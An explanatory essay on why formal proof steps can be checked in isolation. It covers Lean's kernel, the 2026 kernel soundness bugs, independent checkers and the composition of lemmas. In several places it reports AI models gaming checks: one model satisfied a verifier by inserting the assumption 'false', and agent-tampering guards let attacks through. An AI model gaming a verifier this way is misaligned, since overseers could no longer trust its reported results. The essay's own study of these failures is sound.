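# Why a formal proof step can be checked alone and a natural-language step often cannot

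## What it means to check one step of an argument

An argument consists of statements, some of which (the premises) support another (the conclusion). A long argument, such as a mathematical proof or a legal brief, chains many small ones together, so that the conclusion of one serves as a premise for the next. One person can check the whole argument by reading it from beginning to end, or different people or a computer can check the parts separately and combine the results. Mathematicians who write their proofs in a formal language can already check them in parts, and in 2026 this method was used to check a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Arguments in English are harder to divide, because a passage that looks fine alone may depend on something a few pages away.

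### Steps, validity and context

A step is a move in an argument from stated premises to a conclusion. Here is one adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*: if universities charge high fees, only the rich enrol; universities do charge high fees; so only the rich enrol. The step is valid because its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. It is still valid if poor students enrol on scholarships, although the first premise and the conclusion are then false. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises sound. Someone checking a single step normally checks only its validity, and leaves the truth of the premises to whoever checks the steps that led to them.

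Even this step is valid only if "rich" means the same thing both times. If the author defined it early on as the top tenth of earners but later used it for anyone who isn't poor, the step fails, and a checker who has only the three statements can't notice. The missing definition is an example of context, which is whatever a checker needs beyond the words of the step: definitions, earlier text, the purpose of the argument, and general knowledge.

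The general knowledge that a step relies on is easy to overlook. For example, nobody would object to the inference from "Peter is the son of Greg's mother's brother" to "Peter is Greg's cousin", but the checker has to know what a cousin is. Philosophers call this a material consequence because it depends on the content of the words, whereas a formal consequence depends on structure alone. If the author adds a premise that defines "cousin", the step becomes formal.

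Valid deductive steps are also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never overturns them. If A and B together imply C, then A, B and D also imply C, whatever D is. Much other reasoning lacks this property. Someone who has seen only white swans might reasonably conclude that a swan called Smoothy is white, then drop that conclusion on learning that both of Smoothy's parents were black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), the view that everyday reasoning is mostly revisable in this way has gained ground since the 1980s, though some philosophers still maintain that deduction is common well beyond mathematics.

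A formal language removes some of these difficulties. Shapiro and Kouri Kissel, in *Classical First-Order Logic*, define one as a set of strings built up recursively from a fixed alphabet. Its designer lists the symbols and gives rules for making longer expressions out of shorter ones. A program can then decide whether a string belongs to the language and whether a step matches a permitted pattern of inference. Natural languages such as English developed without such rules, and the same sentence can make different claims in different passages. The encyclopedia article *First-Order Logic* credits Leibniz, in the 1680s, with the first proposal to split the study of arguments into a mathematical part and a translational part. In the mathematical part, grammatical form alone guarantees that certain arguments are valid. The translational part covers whether a formula is a good rendering of an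 English sentence, which a program that handles only formulas cannot settle.

### Local checkability

The checker of a step always receives something along with it, perhaps the premises, a proof, or the definitions and earlier results that the step relies on. These are its declared inputs. A step is locally checkable if any two situations that agree on the step and its declared inputs must receive the same correct verdict. In symbols, let V(s, d, c) be the correct verdict on step s with declared inputs d, when the surrounding context is c. The step is locally checkable, given d, if

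V(s, d, c) = V(s, d, c′)

for every pair of contexts c and c′ in which s and d could occur.

If the equation fails for even one pair, no checker who sees only s and d can be reliable. The correct answers differ between the two situations, but the checker sees the same material in both. More skill or care wouldn't help, because s and d don't contain the information needed to tell the situations apart.

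*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) uses an example of a step that passes to explain how a program can prove that a set of logical constraints has no solution. The premises are "x or y" and "x or not y", and the conclusion is x. If x were false, the first premise would force y to be true, which would make the second premise false, so x must be true. The result of the check is the same whether the letters stand for switches in a circuit or meetings in a timetable, and whether the step is the second in the proof or the two-millionth.

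One example of a step that fails comes from an experiment by Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, in which each judge saw a single step of an argument about a movie review. The claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. Two quotations from the review supported it, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other mentioning "slumming brats". These phrases suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Another review could contain the same two phrases and be about actual sixteen-year-olds. The step and its declared inputs would then be the same, but the claim would be true.

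The judges had to say how likely the claim was given the quotations, and that question arguably has the same answer for both reviews, but the answer doesn't settle whether the claim is true of the film. As Ought describes the pattern, a short quotation can make a false claim more than 60% likely, while the full text brings it below 10%. This cannot happen with a valid deductive step because such a step is monotonic, meaning that as long as the premises are true, nothing in the rest of the text can cancel the conclusion.

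Whether a step passes the test depends on which inputs its author declares. If the judge had received the line about the college graduate, the step would rightly have looked much weaker. At the extreme, an author could declare the entire review, or everything anyone knows. Every step would then pass trivially, and checkers could no longer divide the work. So local checkability is useful only when the declared inputs stay small.

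To check a step, someone must also be able to find the verdict, which can be hard even when the verdict is fixed. Whether Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics never depended on who was asking or why, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find out. A formal step is quick to check because a proof comes with it. In the example with x and y, the proof format even requires a note of which earlier lines to use and in what order. An older format leaves out the note, so the checker must search for the right lines.

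### Trusting the check instead of the producer

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language for a machine to check. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the one mathematicians use most. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks the proofs. De Moura (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a suitable kernel takes a few thousand lines of code, and that users need not trust anything else, including the automation that helps find proofs and any AI that writes them. Lean accepts a proof only if it includes every step, even the obvious ones that mathematicians leave out when writing for each other, so formal proofs are very detailed.

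The length of some proofs is one reason to want steps that can be checked alone. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. The version Wiles published in 1995 was 129 pages long. The computer-checked proof that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, written by its model Claude, has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person who read one line per second without sleeping would need about 150 days to finish, and nobody can follow mathematics at that speed. People can still rely on the proof because Lean checked every step and a separate tool confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

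Mechanical checking is also useful because the author of a step may be a stranger, careless, or a machine. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they respect. This is hard to avoid when people have to do the checking, because it takes so much time. After a German prize of 100,000 marks was offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 621 incorrect attempts arrived in the first year, and finding the mistake in each one takes a competent person's time. A mechanical check takes so little effort that the author's reputation hardly matters, and one can let anyone submit a proof and keep whatever passes.

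The same reasoning applies to AI, and some projects already follow it. In the workflow of *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which uses Lean to check the mathematics behind hardware designs, people don't review the proofs. They check only whether the kernel accepted each proof and whether the statement is the one they intended. Philipp had AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications, which formally describe what each program must do.

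All of this depends on whether the checker can be trusted, and a checker's acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds. Philipp found defects in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Philipp also cites a model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting the assumption "false", from which anything follows. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is probably compatible with Philipp's findings. De Moura's claim is plausible when a correct kernel checks a complete proof of a statement that the prover could not change, whereas the model in Philipp's example added an assumption that nobody had allowed. When Philipp tested the AI-built system by planting defects in it, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the surrounding tools, which were meant to keep the agents from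 tampering with the process, let attacks through in six places. People therefore still have to trust part of the system, but that part is much smaller than the whole body of work, and they can examine it once and reuse it for every later proof.

### Two research programmes that rely on small checks

Two rather different proposals in AI safety build on this idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with something like a proof of safety. The scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone can interpret it. When the certificate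 is a formal proof, people don't have to understand the proof either, only the code that checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

The scheme still requires someone to translate informal concepts into formal ones. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, that people disagree about its edge cases, and that the world model may be wrong. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formula about harm, but not that the formula captures what people mean by the word. Capturing that meaning seems to be the harder problem for general-purpose systems.

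The second proposal, factored cognition, stays in natural language and splits a complex thinking task into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes of its own time, but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. That adds 25 hours of work. If each copy can call on 100 more, the next layer adds 2,500 hours, and so on. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes or needs to see the whole problem.

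Ought became interested in the idea because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If people can do their thinking in small recorded pieces, a machine learning system can learn to imitate the pieces, and repeated use of the trained system could then handle problems too large for any one person. This is a central part of Paul Christiano's approach to alignment, Iterated Distillation and Amplification. Working in recorded pieces would also let people supervise the reasoning itself. A tutorial from Ought, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts this with training a system end to end and supervising only its final results.

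Ought describes the contributions it hoped to combine as "small and mostly context-free". The step with x and y is context-free, but the claim about the film depended on context, and the judge had no way of knowing that it did. Whether factored cognition can work therefore depends on what makes a formal step checkable alone, and on how far people can give a step in ordinary language the same properties.

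## How a small kernel checks a formal lemma on its own

The kernel of a proof assistant decides one kind of question over and over. Logicians write the question as a judgement,

Σ; Γ ⊢ t : φ

and read it as "in environment Σ and under assumptions Γ, term t proves φ". The kernel takes the four parts and either accepts or rejects them.

The formula φ is the statement, for example "p implies r". Γ lists the local assumptions and labels each one, so the entry h₁ : p → q means that h₁ stands for an assumed proof of "p implies q". The term t is the proof, written as an expression that combines the assumptions. Σ, the environment, is the library so far. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about Lean's kernel, describes an environment as a map from names to declarations, which include axioms, definitions, theorems and inductive types. An inductive type comes with a list of the ways to build its members.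 For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number.

The step goes from Γ to φ, and its declared inputs are the proof t and the entries of Σ that the proof and the statement use. The judgement does not include who wrote the proof or which larger theorem uses it.

### A small proof by hand

Take three propositions p, q and r, and let Γ contain h₁ : p → q and h₂ : q → r. The goal is p → r. In Lean and similar systems, a proof of "p implies q" behaves like a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The proof of p → r is therefore a function too:

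fun x : p ↦ h₂ (h₁ x)

It takes a proof x of p, applies h₁ to get a proof of q, and applies h₂ to that to get a proof of r. The kernel needs three rules to check it:

- Assumption: a label in Γ proves the statement listed beside it.
- Application: if f proves φ → ψ and a proves φ, then f a proves ψ.
- Function: if t proves ψ once x : φ joins the assumptions, then fun x : φ ↦ t proves φ → ψ without that extra assumption.

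| Line | Term | Proves | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | p | assumption |
| 2 | h₁ | p → q | assumption |
| 3 | h₁ x | q | application, lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | h₂ | q → r | assumption |
| 5 | h₂ (h₁ x) | r | application, lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | fun x : p ↦ h₂ (h₁ x) | p → r | function, line 5 |

At line 3 the kernel checks that h₁ takes a proof of p and that x is one. If the labels were swapped to give h₁ (h₂ x), the check would fail because h₂ takes a proof of q.

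Suppose the library now stores this result under the name *chain*, with the statement that for all propositions p, q and r, if p → q and q → r then p → r. A second lemma adds a fourth proposition s and a third assumption h₃ : r → s, and concludes p → s. Its proof uses *chain* twice:

chain p r s (chain p q r h₁ h₂) h₃

The inner use combines h₁ and h₂ into a proof of p → r, and the outer use combines that with h₃. To check this, the kernel looks up *chain* in Σ, reads its statement and substitutes the propositions. It doesn't need the six lines above. Replacing them with a different proof a thousand lines long wouldn't change the check of the second lemma.

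Lean's tools already use this. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), several commands that search for useful lemmas no longer wait, as of version 4.33.0, for the kernel to finish checking earlier theorems in the same file. Later work can rely on a theorem's statement alone, as long as the kernel checks its proof at some point.

Definitions are different because their bodies are inputs to the check. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel has to unfold the definition of addition and compute. Much of a kernel's work is comparing two expressions this way to see whether they compute to the same result, and one of the bugs described below was in that comparison.

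### Why the rest of the argument doesn't matter

The check can ignore everything outside the judgement partly because every assumption is listed. A proof may use only what is in Γ and Σ. Σ includes the axioms, which the library accepts without proof, and Lean has a command that prints the axioms behind any theorem. Most formal mathematics in Lean relies on the same three axioms, as does the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

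The list of axioms can expose a problem in a proof that Lean marks as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents such a proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean allows a proof to appeal to the result of running compiled code, and the security company had found a text-handling function whose compiled version didn't match its logical definition. For a slice of text at an astronomically large position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel hadn't made a mistake. An appeal to compiled code counts as an axiom, and it appeared on the printed list as a fourth entry next to the usual three, though a reader who looked only at the check marks would have missed it.

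Each symbol also has one fixed definition. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean kernels, includes files that declare the same name twice, which a kernel must reject to pass. A formal author therefore has to use two names for two meanings, which prevents the ambiguity of "rich" in the tuition-fee example.

The rules depend only on the form of expressions. A kernel decides whether the application rule fits line 3 by checking the shapes of the expressions on lines 1 and 2, so two correct kernels can't disagree about it as a matter of judgement.

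Two more properties explain why a verdict reached in isolation still holds when the lemma goes into a larger proof. Logicians call the first one weakening:

if Σ; Γ ⊢ t : φ, then Σ; Γ, x : ψ ⊢ t : φ

where x is a new label. This is monotonicity, written as a rule about proofs. The same holds when Σ gains new entries, so a library can grow for years without anyone having to check its old theorems again.

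The second property, cut, lets a proved lemma take the place of an assumption:

if Σ; Γ ⊢ s : ψ and Σ; Γ, x : ψ ⊢ t : φ, then Σ; Γ ⊢ t[s/x] : φ

Here t[s/x] means t with s in place of x. In the example, one person could assume x : p → r and prove p → s with the term chain p r s x h₃. Another person could prove p → r from h₁ and h₂ without seeing that work. Replacing x with the second term gives the full proof above. So the two can work in either order or at the same time, and they only have to agree on the statement p → r.

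Weakening and cut are theorems about a logic, so mathematicians can prove them once and rely on them for every proof in that logic. They don't establish that a particular program implements the logic correctly.

### What happens before the kernel sees anything

People rarely write terms as explicit as the ones above. A Lean user can mark the three propositions in *chain* as implicit and type just "chain (chain h₁ h₂) h₃". Software called the elaborator then infers the six missing propositions from the types of h₁, h₂ and h₃. It also determines which operation a plus sign stands for, expands notation, and runs tactics, which are small programs that build pieces of a proof.

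Elaboration depends heavily on context. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a Lean file that failed on the ninth day of the Fermat project with "Ambiguous term" errors on at least four lines. Claude traced the errors to the name Gamma. The file had opened two parts of Mathlib to use their names in short form, and both contain a Gamma. One is Euler's Gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers, and the other is a family of groups of integer matrices. A number theorist would have known which one the author meant, and might not even have noticed the clash, but Lean rejected the name. Claude decided to use either the full name, CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma, or a notation that only the groups have.

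A change in another file can alter what a line means. Suppose a file works inside a part of the library called A and contains the line "open B". If someone later adds a part called A.B, the same line opens A.B instead, and names that used to work stop working. Lean added a warning for this in August 2026. The text that people type therefore shares some of English's weakness, since its meaning depends on what surrounds it. Elaboration removes this problem by replacing every short name with a full one before the term reaches the kernel.

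The elaborator is a large program, but a mistake in it is usually harmless to a proof because the kernel rejects bad proof terms. A mistake in elaborating the statement is more serious, because the kernel could then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This risk is part of the separate problem of faithful statements.

### Two designs for a small trusted core

Designers of proof assistants have found two ways to keep the trusted part small. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares them. Lawrence Paulson co-created Isabelle, a proof assistant that uses the LCF architecture.

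Under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the system stores each proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. It stores the proof object, a low-level construction from the rules of the logic, rather than the script the user typed. A person who distrusts the proof assistant and its developers can then write their own checker, and has to trust only that checker and the logic. Lean works this way, as does the older system Rocq, formerly called Coq.

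The LCF architecture takes its name from a system that Robin Milner began at Stanford. By 1972 Milner had found that the main problem with storing proofs was that they filled the memory. The laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte, and dozens of researchers shared it. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. The system has a data type called "theorem", and only a few trusted functions can create a value of that type. One such function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Other code, however long or badly written, can produce a theorem only by calling these functions. A bug in a tactic may therefore make it fail or run forever, but can't produce a false theorem.

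Paulson concedes that a sceptic has to trust the LCF kernel, because there is no certificate for anyone else to check. The memory needed to store proofs is less of a concern now, although proofs have grown along with computers. Whether a system stores its proofs matters more when someone finds a bug in the kernel. People can recheck stored proofs with a corrected kernel or a different one, but with an LCF system they have to rerun the original scripts, which may depend on tactics that have since changed.

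Kernels range from a few hundred lines to several thousand. The kernel of HOL Light, an LCF-style system by John Harrison, is a single file of roughly 500 lines. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports that the core file of one Lean checker, written in Rust, has over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A kernel of a few hundred lines is more practical to verify. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that the inference rules of HOL Light's kernel, including its rules for making definitions, are sound, and that an implementation they generated follows those rules.

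Lean's kernel is bigger partly to make it faster. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a Lean kernel written in Lean, reports that nobody found a soundness bug, a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of something false, in the kernel throughout Lean 3's release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel and added fast arithmetic on large numbers, built-in support for nested inductive types, and a direct way to extract a component from a structure. These features introduced some soundness bugs. The paper also cites a proof that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened version of standard set theory is. As far as anyone knows, the faults have been in the program and not in the logic.

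### The bugs of 2026

De Moura's claim that a proof cannot be gamed assumes that the kernel is correct. Between July and September 2026, people found a series of soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, several with the help of AI. Most of these bugs let an input bypass one of the properties listed above, which are supposed to make isolated checking safe.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July. The kernel didn't check one kind of declaration for free variables, which are references to assumptions that are not on the list. Only a malicious program running inside the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug didn't affect people using comparator, the tool they are supposed to use when they don't trust a proof's author, which checks an exported copy of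 the proof.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, first author on the HOL Light soundness proof, published something more alarming, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. The disproof had no gaps marked as unfinished, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

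The disproof was wrong. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's account. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and the team had a fix ready an hour later. The kernel had mishandled nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily rewrites such a type into a group of simpler types that refer to each other. If the original had a parameter that did not appear in its contents, the rewriting dropped that parameter. The kernel then never checked the expression the author had supplied for it, so a meaningless expression could be accepted.

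Ordinary users couldn't trigger this bug, because the elaborator checks the same spot and rejects the expression. Triggering it took a program that sent the declaration straight to the kernel. A small trusted core is supposed to mean that nobody has to trust the elaborator, but in practice the elaborator had been doing some of the kernel's checking, which probably helped to hide the gap.

Unlike the July bug that Hulin found, this one also worked against comparator. The release of 10 August made twelve changes to the kernel, including the two fixes already described. Lean describes five of the twelve as fixing soundness problems, two of which affected comparator users. In one of the others, a user could choose a name that clashed with one the kernel creates internally for nested types, which broke the rule that each symbol has only one definition.

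Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, found with the company's internal models, and Lean's developers fixed them on 21 August. The most instructive, number 14806, was in how the kernel compares expressions. Its test for whether two expressions are the same up to computation is sound, so a yes is always correct, but it is incomplete, so it sometimes gives a no for a pair that matches. The test can therefore give a yes for a and b, a yes for b and c, and a no for a and c. To save time, the kernel stored each yes by putting the two expressions into a common group. Comparing a with b and b with c put all three in one group, which changed the result for a and c from no to yes.

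The new answer was correct, since a matches c whenever a matches b and b matches c. The danger came from getting both answers in one session. When someone defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor for it, which provides proof by induction on that type and rules for computing. A crafted input used the changing answers to produce a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, which made it possible to prove "false".

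This is a literal failure of local checkability, though in the program and not in the logic. Let K(s, d, c) be the verdict that the kernel actually gives on step s with declared inputs d, after a history c of earlier comparisons. The correct verdict never depended on c, but K did, so for some pair of histories

K(s, d, c) ≠ K(s, d, c′)

This cache changed results, when it should only have saved work. The repaired kernel stores each answer under the exact pair of expressions it belongs to, so the answer again depends only on that pair.

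The second of Selsam's bugs, number 14807, involved a guard that stops anyone from extracting data from a proof. Lean needs this guard because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Without it, someone could extract different numbers from two "equal" proofs, and those numbers would have to be equal too. The guard applies only to propositions, and when the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed the expression wasn't one instead of rejecting it. In the third bug, number 14838, a counter that tracks whether a piece of memory is still in use could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could also use that to prove "false".

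The last of these is unrelated to logic, and it shows that the trusted base includes more than the kernel's source code. The same release made Lean require a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to false results in rare cases.

According to Lean, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source but not to people who only check their own work. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one. But many proofs now come from AI systems that search hard for anything that passes, and such systems are an untrusted source. The Fermat run ended on 17 August, four days before the fixes for Selsam's bugs came out. Anthropic published the whole proof, so anyone can check it with the corrected kernels.

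### Independent kernels and smaller ones

Lean's developers have responded mainly by adding more checkers. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. According to the presentation, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The record from the summer partly supports this, with exceptions.

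| False proof | What other kernels did |
|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof" (14576) | A week-old nanoda accepted it because of a second, unrelated bug; lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel |
| Changing comparisons (14806) | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Skipped guard (14807) | nanoda accepted it; the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the bug |
| Counter overflow (14838) | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected |

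So false proofs have twice passed two kernels. In the Collatz case, the official kernel never inspected one expression, and the old nanoda inspected it but accepted it because of a separate bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was already fixed a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Users who rely on a second kernel therefore need current versions of both.

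Independence is also a matter of degree. According to the Arena's page on lean4lean, published by Lean, the checker derives directly from the C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". In the results from late November 2026, lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the collection and accepted 143 of the 150 valid ones. It checked all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes. One of the seven valid proofs it rejected was on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Wrongly rejecting a proof is much less harmful than accepting an invalid one, because somebody will look into the rejection. The 97 rejections are encouraging, although a test collection contains only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

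In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, written in about 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends this kind of check by arguing that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This argument works well for accidental errors. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both accept only one bad proof in a million. But that low rate doesn't protect against a prover that searches for something both kernels accept, because it isn't drawing bad proofs at random and needs only one such proof to exist. More kernels still make the search harder, especially when their designs differ.

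Paulson would prefer the kernel to do less. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Isabelle and HOL Light build inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from simpler parts that the kernel checks, so a bug in the building code would normally make the construction fail. Lean does this work inside the kernel, where a bug can make a false statement provable. Several of the bugs from the summer were in this code.

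Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and its kernel evaluates recursive functions directly, which makes proofs that rely on computation much faster to check. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation and has to derive such results step by step. Whether the speed is worth the added risk of a larger kernel depends on who submits the proofs, and the case for a smaller kernel gets stronger as more of them come from AI.

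Lean has since changed its kernel in a way that partly answers Paulson, without removing anything. The kernel used to generate recursors and add them to the library with no further check. Since August it has checked each one after generating it, including whether its computation rules preserve types. According to Lean, this catches recursors whose type and rule disagree. The kernel now checks some of its own output, just as it checks proofs from any other source.

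Paulson's older proposal is that formal proofs should be legible, with their intermediate claims written out, so that a mathematician can follow them without trusting a kernel or any other software. In an exchange with Makarius on the Isabelle mailing list, Paulson mentions mathematicians who worry even about cosmic rays disrupting the computer, a view he finds extreme. A legible proof can also reveal a wrong definition, because the steps stop following the reasoning a reader expects. Nobody can read 17 million lines this way, but a person can still read the definitions and the main intermediate statements.

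## How separately checked lemmas are joined into one proof

The cut rule lets a proved lemma replace an assumption, so in principle people can assemble a proof of any size from parts checked by different machines. But the parts must also fit together, and checking one part gives no information about the others.

Inside a single Lean project, the kernel does most of the work of ensuring that lemmas fit together. It adds theorems to the environment one at a time, so a proof can use only what is already there, and all proofs share the same definitions. If separate machines check the lemmas, each in its own small environment, someone has to find another way to ensure that the definitions match and that no lemmas depend on each other in a circle.

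### What must hold besides each check

Suppose a project has n theorems, and theorem n is the goal. Theorem i has the statement φᵢ and the proof tᵢ, which relies on some of the project's other theorems, its children. A separate check of theorem i establishes

Σ; xⱼ : φⱼ for every child j ⊢ tᵢ : φᵢ

where Σ is the library that all the theorems share. The verdict is conditional: φᵢ holds if the children's statements do. A theorem without children holds outright. To join the parts, start with the childless theorems, use cut to put their proofs into their parents, and repeat this one level up until you reach the goal. The result is a single term that proves φₙ from Σ alone.

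Separately checked lemmas can be joined into one proof only if each lemma's proof has exactly the type of the statement that the parent proofs using it rely on. Suppose a parent proof uses the lemma "every n ≥ 0 has property P", and someone proves it only for n ≥ 1. Both proofs pass their separate checks, but the joined proof doesn't cover n = 0.

No proof may use an extra axiom or a placeholder. Lean's placeholder is the word "sorry", which closes any goal so that people can work on later parts of an unfinished proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the blue check marks beside a theorem appear even when a theorem it depends on contains a sorry. The marks show only that the theorem's own proof is correct if its dependencies are. The command that prints a theorem's axioms covers all of its dependencies, and it lists a sorry in any of them as an axiom called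 sorryAx.

The graph that links theorems to their children must also have no cycles. Let A be "49 is even" and B be "7 is even". A can be proved from B because the square of an even number is even, and B can be proved from A because a whole number is even if its square is. Each proof passes its own check, even though both statements are false.

All the lemmas must use the same version of each definition. One file might define the natural numbers to start at 0 and another to start at 1. "Every natural number has a reciprocal" is a theorem in the second file, but a proof in the first file that relied on it could conclude that 0 has a reciprocal. The same problem can arise within a single library when a new version changes a definition but keeps its name.

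A Lean project can build without errors even though Lean has never checked the proof of the main theorem. This can happen if the build process doesn't compile the file containing that theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, includes checking that the build compiles this file.

### Prove2Me's statements and proof-sketches

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that handles most of these conditions by design. People and AI agents submit theorems to it, and other agents prove them. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative of letting all the agents fill in the sorries of one shared set of files doesn't scale. Whenever an agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files interfere with each other's work.

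Prove2Me stores the statement of a theorem apart from its proofs. Each theorem has a card with a description in ordinary language, the imports it needs, and the formal statement, which ends in "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A proof is a separate Lean file that declares a theorem named "solution". The platform compiles this file and accepts it if the type of "solution" exactly matches the statement on the card and the file contains no "sorry" or new axiom. It compiles the statement and the proof with the same fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib. A theorem can have several proofs, and an agent can also disprove it by proving its negation.

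Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it. Without this rule, an agent stuck on a hard lemma could weaken the statement after a parent had used it, and the parent's accepted proof would then depend on a statement nobody had proved.

A proof may import any theorem on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof with such imports a proof-sketch. Their example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019 through a theorem about hypercubes. The corners of an n-dimensional hypercube are the strings of n bits, and an edge joins two strings that differ in one place. Huang's theorem says that if you choose 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, then some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. In four dimensions, any nine of the sixteen corners include one with at least two neighbours among the nine.

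The proof uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. It needs three main lemmas:

- Spectrum: a certain matrix Aₙ, with one row and one column for each corner, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- Interlacing (Cauchy): take a symmetric N × N matrix and keep only m of its rows and the same m columns. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the large matrix and μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … those of the small one, then μᵢ ≥ λᵢ₊ₙ₋ₘ, where the N in the subscript is the size of the large matrix.
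- Degree bound: if a symmetric matrix has only the entries −1, 0 and 1, and is zero wherever a graph has no edge, then its largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours in the graph.

A small fourth lemma connects Aₙ with the edges of the hypercube. The proof then takes the submatrix of Aₙ whose rows and columns belong to the chosen corners. Aₙ has N = 2ⁿ rows and the submatrix has m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so the interlacing lemma with i = 1 compares the submatrix's largest eigenvalue, μ₁, with the eigenvalue of Aₙ at position 1 + N − m = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The first 2ⁿ⁻¹ eigenvalues of Aₙ all equal √n, so μ₁ ≥ √n. By the degree bound, some chosen corner has at least μ₁ chosen neighbours, and therefore at least √n.

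The proof-sketch imports the four lemmas and spells out this argument. Lean can check the sketch before anyone has proved Cauchy's theorem, which can itself be proved without downloading the sketch. Chen and colleagues state the guarantee as Property 1: the theorem "is verified if all imported child lemmas are verified". When an agent proves the last remaining lemma, the platform marks the parent theorem as proved.

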